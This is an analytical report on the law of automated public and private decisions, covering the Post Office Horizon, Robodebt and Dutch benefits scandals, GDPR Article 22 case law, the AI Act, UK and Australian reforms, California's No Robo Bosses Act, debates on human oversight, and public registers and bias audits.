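English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the rule arose. A 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the machine was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms. The presumption replaced it in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

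A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it worked. The threshold for rebuttal is low in principle, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. But *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing by academics and lawyers, argues that defendants often find the challenge "insurmountable" when a large institution runs the system. Evidence of a fault is usually in the error logs, which the institution holds. A peer said in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that the Post Office had disclosed no error logs in the 18 years before 2019.

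There is a good argument that campaigners overstate the importance of the legal presumption that computers are reliable. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the blog Post Office Scandal, notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. At Misra's trial a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, so the jury did not have to rely on a presumption. Infolaw considers it partly true that the Post Office's failure to disclose documents was the main cause. The presumption could still have done harm without anyone mentioning it, because prosecutors who don't have to prove that software works have little reason to ask for its error logs.

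### Where reform stands

The ministry asked for views between January and April 2025. It suggested a new rule for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of plagiarism detectors. The rule would not cover breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records, such as text messages. Without such a limit, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone was reliable every time they wanted to show a jury a message.

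In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the 1984 requirement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The requirement might not have helped Misra much, since the engineer who testified could presumably have signed a certificate too. An expert witness commenting on the Post Office Scandal blog recalls endless arguments about who was qualified to sign the old certificates, and that in one famous case a department store detective signed.

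Chakrabarti withdrew that proposal and returned in March with a better one. It would have let courts accept unchallenged computer evidence as before, but required them to satisfy themselves that any other computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody could reasonably challenge it. The government had earlier argued that a stricter rule would cause long delays because almost every criminal case uses computer evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, replied in the Lords that France, Germany and India all demand more proof than England does and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament).

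Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment too, after Arbuthnot left a meeting with the minister believing that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Arbuthnot complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. New rules could still fix much of the problem if they made prosecutors hand over error logs early, but by September 2026 the ministry's consultation page still showed no outcome.

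### Who knew, and what stopped them

In each scandal, somebody inside the organisation or close to it had described the problem years before the organisation changed course.

| | Warning | Response | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014: lawyers say averaging does not accord with the law | No sign that anyone passed it to the department running the scheme | November 2019 |
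| Dutch benefits | March 2017: Palmen says the authority should compensate parents | Managers do not follow the advice | 2020 |
| Horizon | July 2013: the barrister Simon Clarke says Fujitsu's expert witness failed to disclose known bugs | The Post Office does not tell the people it has already convicted until 2020 | December 2019, after the High Court finds Horizon unreliable |

The problem of many hands explains part of the delay in Australia, where one department had the legal advice and another ran the scheme. It explains much less of the delay in the Netherlands and at the Post Office, because Palmen and Clarke each gave a clear warning to people in the organisation responsible. By then, those people had more to lose by accepting the warnings. Parents at other childcare agencies might also have claims if Palmen was right about one agency, and every conviction that relied on the expert's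 evidence was in doubt if Clarke was right about him. The longer an organisation ignores complaints, the more harm it has to admit when it accepts one, so delay makes the admission harder.

Outsiders eventually made the complaints effective by combining them. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, helped found an alliance of victims in 2009, and 555 of them later took the Post Office to the High Court. Because they sued together, they no longer had to explain each shortfall separately, and the judge could examine Horizon itself.

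### Was the software incidental?

One could argue that management and law failed in these cases, and that the software hardly mattered. Income averaging needs only a calculator. Dutch judges could have applied the all-or-nothing rule to paper files. Horizon was an ordinary accounting program, and no program of its size is free of bugs. Harold Thimbleby, however, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, blames the combination of unreliable software and "management in denial".

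The objection is right about how these systems went wrong, so we should doubt that better algorithms would have prevented the scandals. An accurate risk model would not have changed the Dutch recovery rule, and a bug-free program would not have made income averaging lawful.

Automation increased the number of people the mistakes reached. Australian officials had occasionally used averaging before Robodebt, when staff checked about 20,000 cases a year. At that pace, checking 433,000 people would have taken more than 21 years. By late 2016 the automated scheme was starting about 20,000 cases a week. It was faster largely because it removed the staff who used to look for payslips, who were also the people most likely to notice that the debts were false.

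Automation also made the results harder to dispute. A sub-postmaster with paper ledgers could check her own entries for mistakes, but she could not fully trace the totals Horizon produced. This difficulty mattered less in the Netherlands, where parents knew which payment they had failed to prove and lost because of the rule. However, because the authority used risk scores, a parent could not find out why it had chosen to examine her.

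In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned that the government could repeat Robodebt and gave the aged care assessment tool as one example, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

Software can also speed up correction if the organisation keeps good records. Once the Australian government accepted in 2020 that it had to repay people, it could search its files for debts based on averaged income and refund hundreds of thousands of recipients without waiting for each to complain. British officials have had more trouble finding the Post Office's victims. The Justice Gap reports that MPs fear incomplete records will cause the compensation schemes to miss many eligible people, and that 174 people have not answered letters asking about convictions that the government may be able to quash. A lawyer for the victims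 thinks many of them are too frightened to deal with the letters.

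## Legal rights to a human decision, an explanation and an appeal

People who received Robodebt notices could appeal, and some won, but many had no idea how the department had calculated the debt. Lawmakers in several countries have tried to guarantee people the right to have a human reconsider an automated decision, to receive an explanation of it and to contest it. Most of these rights apply only if no person really took part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, even one who does very little.

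### Europe's ban on solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018 and covers companies and public bodies that use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application is one example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't object.

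The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The person must still be able to obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the result.

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that the GDPR's introductory text explains "solely" as "without any human intervention". In joint guidelines in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of this phrase, which would let an organisation escape the ban by having somebody click a button. They said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision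 and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 was harder to apply when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

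This left OQ in much the same position as Derek Mobley in his case against Workday. She couldn't get the formula from the lender either, because lenders generally don't have it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions, and the bank could not fulfil it.

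Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering banks whose staff take part but follow the score almost every time. On that reading, a bank would gain little by adding a passive reviewer. But the judgment sets no percentage, so a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores can't easily tell whether it is covered.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A credit agency's legal duties therefore depend partly on what its customers do with its scores. The agency might not know how customers use them, and the person being scored almost certainly won't.

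### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained the assessment properly. Dun & Bradstreet provided no more information, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

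CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought that, to check the agency's account, CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because most people would understand neither. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

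Suppose a woman scores 580 when she needs 600, and the agency tells her that five years at her current address instead of one would have added 30 points. If the agency has the wrong date for her move, she can get it corrected. If the date is right, she knows why she failed but can't tell whether people who have moved recently are worse at paying their bills. To find out, somebody would have to examine the payment records of thousands of people.

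A company can no longer withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. The judgment came more than five years after CK won her first ruling, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €120 a year.

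### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make human oversight possible before anyone complains. This requirement applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support those overseers.

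The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so this right could help many people whom Article 22 leaves out.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

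The Act also leaves a gap, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people wrote. Several of the cases described earlier involved such software, including Australia's aged care algorithm and the income averaging in Robodebt, so the Act's oversight duties would probably not have applied to them if they had been European. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automation of any sort, including software of this kind.

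### Britain replaces the ban with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now make significant decisions about people without any human involvement, as long as it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

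People get similar safeguards in the UK and the EU if their bank could already rely on one of the European exceptions. The difference between the two systems matters more where no exception would apply. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that employers in the EU remain much more restricted than British ones in fully automating recruitment.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's health, reliability or performance at work, for example. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could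 say that rubber-stamping doesn't count as meaningful, or that some of it does.

The Act is much more lenient towards the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" the result. A decision therefore doesn't count as automated if an official could have intervened, even if she never did.

If a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, none of the four safeguards in Article 22C applies. Suppose two councils use the same software to assess applications for housing support. The first sends out the software's decisions automatically, so it must tell applicants about them and let them contest the result. At the second, an officer reads each file and usually agrees with the software. Applicants there have no rights under Article 22C, even if the software misled the officer. They may be able to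 appeal under housing law, but they might never learn that software was involved.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence in 2026 that people often don't know AI has influenced a decision about them, or that they can challenge its use, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The committee called for an AI bill. The government did not commit to one in its response, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

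### Could a 1976 schools case fill the gap?

Samiul Huq argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (December 2026) that judges already have a way to protect people whose cases an official decided with a computer's help. He relies on a case from the 1970s. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate and it had little time to choose the pupils, so he ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to abolish selection.

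The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the education secretary. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on a computer's recommendation needs information about the computer as well as the case. The public authority should therefore make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and inquire further the more it depends on the system. This duty would help the applicants to the second council, because it applies whether or not a person was meaningfully involved. Lawyers already give similar advice. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may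 struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from.

The main difficulty is that the courts demand little of public authorities. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that the standard can stay, because an official who relies heavily on a system may need information about its reliability to make a rational decision.

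Huq is probably right about an authority that made no inquiries. His argument applies much less clearly to one that made poor inquiries. Australia's health department, for example, could cite a large trial and a consultancy's review of its aged care tool. A British judge might well find that a reasonable department could have been satisfied with that evidence, despite the review's limited scope.

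A duty to inquire also doesn't stop an authority from continuing to use a tool after learning that it makes errors. The Home Office tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews, and found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines whether the department's tools are lawful. On the Tameside point alone, a department that has measured its error rate is in a stronger position than one that hasn't, however high the rate is. A claimant would need another argument to show that using such a tool for asylum claims was unlawful.

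One British case does support the idea that authorities must investigate their software. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. An officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not think this was enough, because people also misidentify faces. The court based this part of its ruling on public bodies' duty under equality law to consider discrimination, not on Tameside. Equality law may therefore be the stronger argument where a system could be biased, while Huq's argument would be more useful where a system is simply inaccurate.

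Zerilli's *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* describes another legal argument, that uncritical reliance on an algorithm could amount to "fettering" discretion, as when a public body follows a policy without considering the case. This argument fits a passive reviewer better than Tameside does, because it concerns her conduct and not only what the authority knew about the software. Fettering would be hard to prove without records of how she worked.

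All these arguments depend on somebody going to court. A claimant normally has to start her case within three months, and a judge who finds in her favour will usually tell the authority to decide again without telling it what to decide. She also has to know that a computer was involved, and the Tameside duty doesn't require anyone to tell her.

### An official who approves 200 recommendations a day

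A hypothetical official at a benefits agency receives 200 recommendations a day and approves 198 of them. If she works eight hours without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each recommendation.

Neither European nor British law sets a minimum time for a human review or a maximum approval rate, and either limit would be hard to choose. A reviewer might approve 99% of the software's decisions because 99% of them are right. A court would need to know whether the reviewer opens the files, has information the software lacks, understands the rules and can change a result without getting into trouble.

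| What the official does | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without opening the file | Solely automated, so the agency needs an exception, usually a law with safeguards | Solely automated, so the agency must provide the four safeguards |
| Reads the file but may not change the result | Solely automated under the 2018 guidelines, because she lacks authority | Probably solely automated |
| Reads the file and can change the result | Probably outside Article 22, unless an outside company's score settles nearly every case | Probably outside Article 22C |

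In the EU, the claimant's rights could depend on who produced the scores. If an outside company supplied them and the official nearly always followed them, SCHUFA suggests that each score was itself an automated decision. If the agency produced the scores itself, its lawyers could argue that SCHUFA dealt with a gap in legal protection that arises when one organisation produces the score and another makes the decision, and that no such gap exists here because the agency has all the information. That would be a strange reason for giving the claimant fewer rights, but the judges did emphasise that three parties were involved. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit.

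The agency would need about four times as many officials to give each case ten minutes. In Britain it could instead admit that nobody is meaningfully involved and provide the safeguards. If 5% of applicants contested their results, an official could spend half an hour on each of the ten cases a day and finish in five hours. Those ten people would get far more attention than anyone gets now, so the British approach may be better than a European ban that agencies avoid by using hurried reviewers.

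But the other 190 people would get no human attention, and some of them would receive wrong decisions and not contest them. Very few of the Australians assessed with the aged care tool seem to have asked for a review. If only 1% of the benefits agency's applicants did so, the official would reconsider two cases a day.

### Australia names a decision-maker who has not seen the case

Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. Many of its federal laws let an agency head arrange for a computer to make decisions, and treat those decisions as the agency head's own. An affected person can therefore name the agency head in an appeal, even though the agency head has never seen the person's file.

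Without such a law, it can be unclear whether a computer has made a decision. In 2018 the Federal Court considered a tax office letter that a computer had generated from a template. The office appeared to be offering to cancel the interest on a taxpayer's debt if he paid a lump sum. The taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, paid, but the office later said it had never agreed to cancel the interest. By two votes to one, the judges held that there had been no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The tax office therefore did not have to honour the letter.

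The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on a framework for federal agencies in November 2024 and is still planning one.

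A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, would allow computers to make evaluative determinations. These require judgement, unlike checking whether an applicant is under 65. For example, the scheme's officials already have to decide whether a particular kind of support is "reasonable and necessary", and two careful people can disagree about that.

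A computer could make such judgements more consistent, which was also the government's argument for the aged care tool. But a right to review would then help only if the reviewer could replace the computer's judgement with her own. Unless a framework gave someone this power, applicants would be in the same position as older Australians now, who can appeal but cannot have a person replace the tool's judgement.

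### California restricts automated firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027 an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that the law covers any score, classification or recommendation from software that helps a person make a decision or makes it for them, so it applies to tools much simpler than chatbots.

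If the employer "primarily relies" on the software, it must have a person corroborate the decision. This reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and give contact details for someone who can answer questions. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

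This is stricter than the British test in one way, because the duties still apply when a person takes part in the decision. The burden of proof also helps employees. Once an employee shows that the employer used such a system to discipline or fire her, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The corroboration rule is weaker than it looks, because a manager can satisfy it by checking a recommendation against the data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a woman for working too slowly, but a faulty scanner failed to record a third of her packages. The scanner's data will match the recommendation, although the manager would learn much more by talking to her supervisor. The person named in the notice also only has to answer questions, and needn't have the power to reinstate her.

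Enforcement is limited too. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation. Employees cannot sue directly under the law, though California's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can take employers to court. Employees may also try to enforce it through a separate state law that lets them seek penalties on the state's behalf. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement if the agreement meets certain conditions, such as protecting employees against algorithmic discrimination.

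Legislators narrowed the bill to get it signed. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor in 2025 because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with harmless tools, Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The final law gives no protection to job applicants such as Mobley. Early versions of the new bill would also have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of 12 months of their data, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

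### Do oversight rules make systems safer?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. He argued that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

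He also argued that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person if something goes wrong. Australia's aged care minister, for example, defended the funding algorithm by pointing to the human assessors.

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could not go ahead until the public and its representatives had reviewed the justification and given their approval.

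One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe other roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), such as treating people with dignity, giving reasons and taking responsibility. A woman who has lost her benefits may reasonably want to speak to someone who understands what that means, even if the conversation doesn't make the decision more accurate. This is a good reason to let her reach a person who can help, but it does little to justify relying on the official who has 2.4 minutes per case and never meets her.

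Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work, but only if overseers have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and suitable intentions. The child welfare staff in Pennsylvania, who heard the callers' accounts and could override the software, met at least the first two conditions. Green's proposal could allow cases like theirs, since the agency could present the evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes. His objection applies much more strongly to laws that rely on reviewers to catch mistakes without requiring anyone to check that they do.

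Green's own remedy also has weaknesses. Elected politicians can approve bad systems, as Australian ministers did with Robodebt, and a government expecting to save money may not examine the evidence closely. Approval in advance also can't correct a mistake about a particular person, who would still need a right to contest the decision. Green wrote about governments, and a similar rule for companies would need a regulator to examine their evidence, because voters don't elect the people who choose an insurer's or a private employer's software.

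The requirement to test reviewers could be useful even without a public vote. If the benefits agency planted 100 errors among the official's cases, as airports do with X-ray images, and she caught only ten, the agency could no longer honestly describe her as a safeguard. It would have to give her fewer cases, improve the software or stop using it.

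## Registers, impact assessments and audits

An agency that tests its reviewers still has to show somebody the results, and a public register can do part of this job. It lists the automated systems an organisation uses, usually with each system's purpose, supplier and data sources. An entry normally leads to no action unless a journalist, researcher or politician takes it up. In an impact assessment, an organisation records a system's likely harms and safeguards before using it. Officials read the assessment and may demand stricter safeguards for a riskier system. An audit tests a system already in use, or checks whether its users have followed the rules, and can lead to a fine if the law provides for one.

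Registers, impact assessments and audits could help people who don't know that a decision about them was automated, and so are unlikely to use a right to an explanation or an appeal. But these instruments can only help if organisations complete them and the records contain what an investigator needs.

### Which records an investigator needs

Many proposals for holding software accountable concentrate on explaining the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh's *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) starts from English administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the result was right. The paper calls a system reviewable if its records let somebody examine the whole process, from the decision to acquire the system to its effect on one person. The table lists the paper's four stages and shows how they apply to Australia's aged care tool.

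| Stage | Records | What an investigator could learn about the aged care tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, contracts, advice | Why the department removed the override, and what it had asked its consultants to check |
| Model building | Sources of data, choices about what to measure, test results | How experts turned answers into funding levels, and which version they tested |
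| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, software version, what staff saw and did | Whether an assessor entered a wrong answer or the algorithm gave a wrong level for the right answers |
| Investigation | Earlier audits, complaints and repairs | Whether the 132 decisions that the department changed on review had a common cause |

Records of individual decisions have to show what happened, because daily work often differs from the written procedure. Cigna had a doctor's signature on every denial, but only a record of the doctors' time showed that they spent 1.2 seconds on each.

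Some gaps in the records are unintentional. Staff may not write down why they chose a threshold because it doesn't occur to them that anyone will ask. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". But recording everything can leave an investigator with too many files to work through, and expose claimants' private details if the files leak. Cobbe and colleagues recommend working out who is likely to need an account of each stage, and keeping records those people can understand. They also concede that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

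### Australian agencies authorised to automate

Australian freedom of information law requires federal agencies to publish information about their powers and how they make decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees that law, searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. It wanted to know whether an ordinary person could use fairly simple searches to find out if an agency was automating decisions.

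According to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine (39%) referred to automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten (43%) did not mention the subject. None had published a policy on automated decision making.

The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only two of the 19 agencies. It could not tell whether the other 17 automated decisions, because an agency may have authority to automate and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask. These figures therefore don't show that all 19 were hiding something, but they are still a poor result. If the regulator can't discover by searching whether 17 agencies automate decisions, a person who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to find out.

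Agencies leave some automated systems undisclosed because they don't count them as AI. The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC* describes an agency that said it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making, although it calculated fees automatically. The agency's statement could be true, because calculating a fee doesn't require AI. Robodebt didn't require it either. The OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, including simple calculators, and to list the decisions they use it for.

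The review did not name any of the agencies or criticise any individually, so none had to defend its silence in public. One stronger provision in the freedom of information law bars an agency from disadvantaging a person by applying an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. But she has to discover the rule before she can use this protection.

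Mondaq describes a further duty, scheduled to begin on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by Australian privacy law will have to list, in their privacy policies, the kinds of important decisions about people that they leave to software or base largely on its output. People will be able to learn from these lists that a program may be involved, but not what it did in their own case.

### Canada's questionnaire

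Since 2019, a Canadian government directive has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions about people. The department answers a questionnaire, and its total score places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but systems at levels I and II can decide without direct human involvement.

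Safeguards can lower a system's impact level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the method deducts 15% from the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% of the maximum would then fall from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The department that wants the system also answers the questions, so it has a reason to describe its safeguards generously.

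*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studies the assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Immigration officers make all refusals, and they do not see the system's analysis, which is a sensible protection against automation bias.

The assessment contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, but only nine of the risk questions ask for a long answer. It places the system at level II, for moderate and reversible effects. The department reports that it tests for bias and logs overrides, but much of this material is not public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and suggested trying more complex ones. The department kept its decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, because it was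 easier to explain.

That choice made the system easier for officials to check, but it did not help applicants much. The researchers collected about 3,200 posts from Canadian immigration forums on Reddit, roughly 5% of which concerned visitor visas. An officer had refused one poster's friend a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, partly because his finances were "insufficient". The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times or wondered whether an American visa would speed up the process. The published assessment gives little information on what makes an application complex or how the sorting affects the wait.

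People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, and an officer's vague refusal letter would be just as confusing if no software had sorted the file. The study shows that a department can complete a long assessment without answering the questions applicants ask, though it doesn't show that the system treated anyone unfairly. Keeping the analysis from officers also means they can't explain to an applicant why her file went into a slower queue.

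The study also casts doubt on the rating of the effects as reversible. Officers refused visas to the parents of one woman who wanted them with her when she gave birth in November. An approval in January would reverse the refusal, but her parents would still have missed the birth.

### What Canada's register leaves out

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, not the public. The entries typically described what the software could do and how much time it would save. They rarely explained how staff learned to use it, how often it made mistakes, or how much freedom staff had to disagree with it.

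One system at the border agency draws on 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches and flag travellers. Its register entry gives almost no information about how officers treat a flag. A traveller's chance of being stopped could depend heavily on whether officers have to act on every flag or treat it as a hint.

The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that summarises visa applications so that officers can decide them faster, though Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another name. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers relied on the summaries instead of reading the full applications. The immigration department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. Though that may be accurate, it is a poor reason to leave out a tool that shapes what officers read.

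They also found few completed impact assessments among the registered systems. They cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public assessment. Some of those tools may not have needed one, so the count does not show how often the law was broken.

The researchers studied only the register's entries, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it. Without the register, outsiders could not have counted the systems or discovered that Microsoft supplied 46 of them. The government could fix many of the omissions cheaply by adding questions to the form, such as who may override the system and how often they do.

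A longer form wouldn't reveal a system that a department never reports. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, raised this problem in a report, according to City & State New York (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show how many are missing.

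### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* also requires private employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit.

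The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 120 of 800 women (15%), the impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant sue under discrimination law.

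If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss serious bias. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, and 40 of those are from men, she sees 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The audit also does not cover age, so it would not have tested the age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday.

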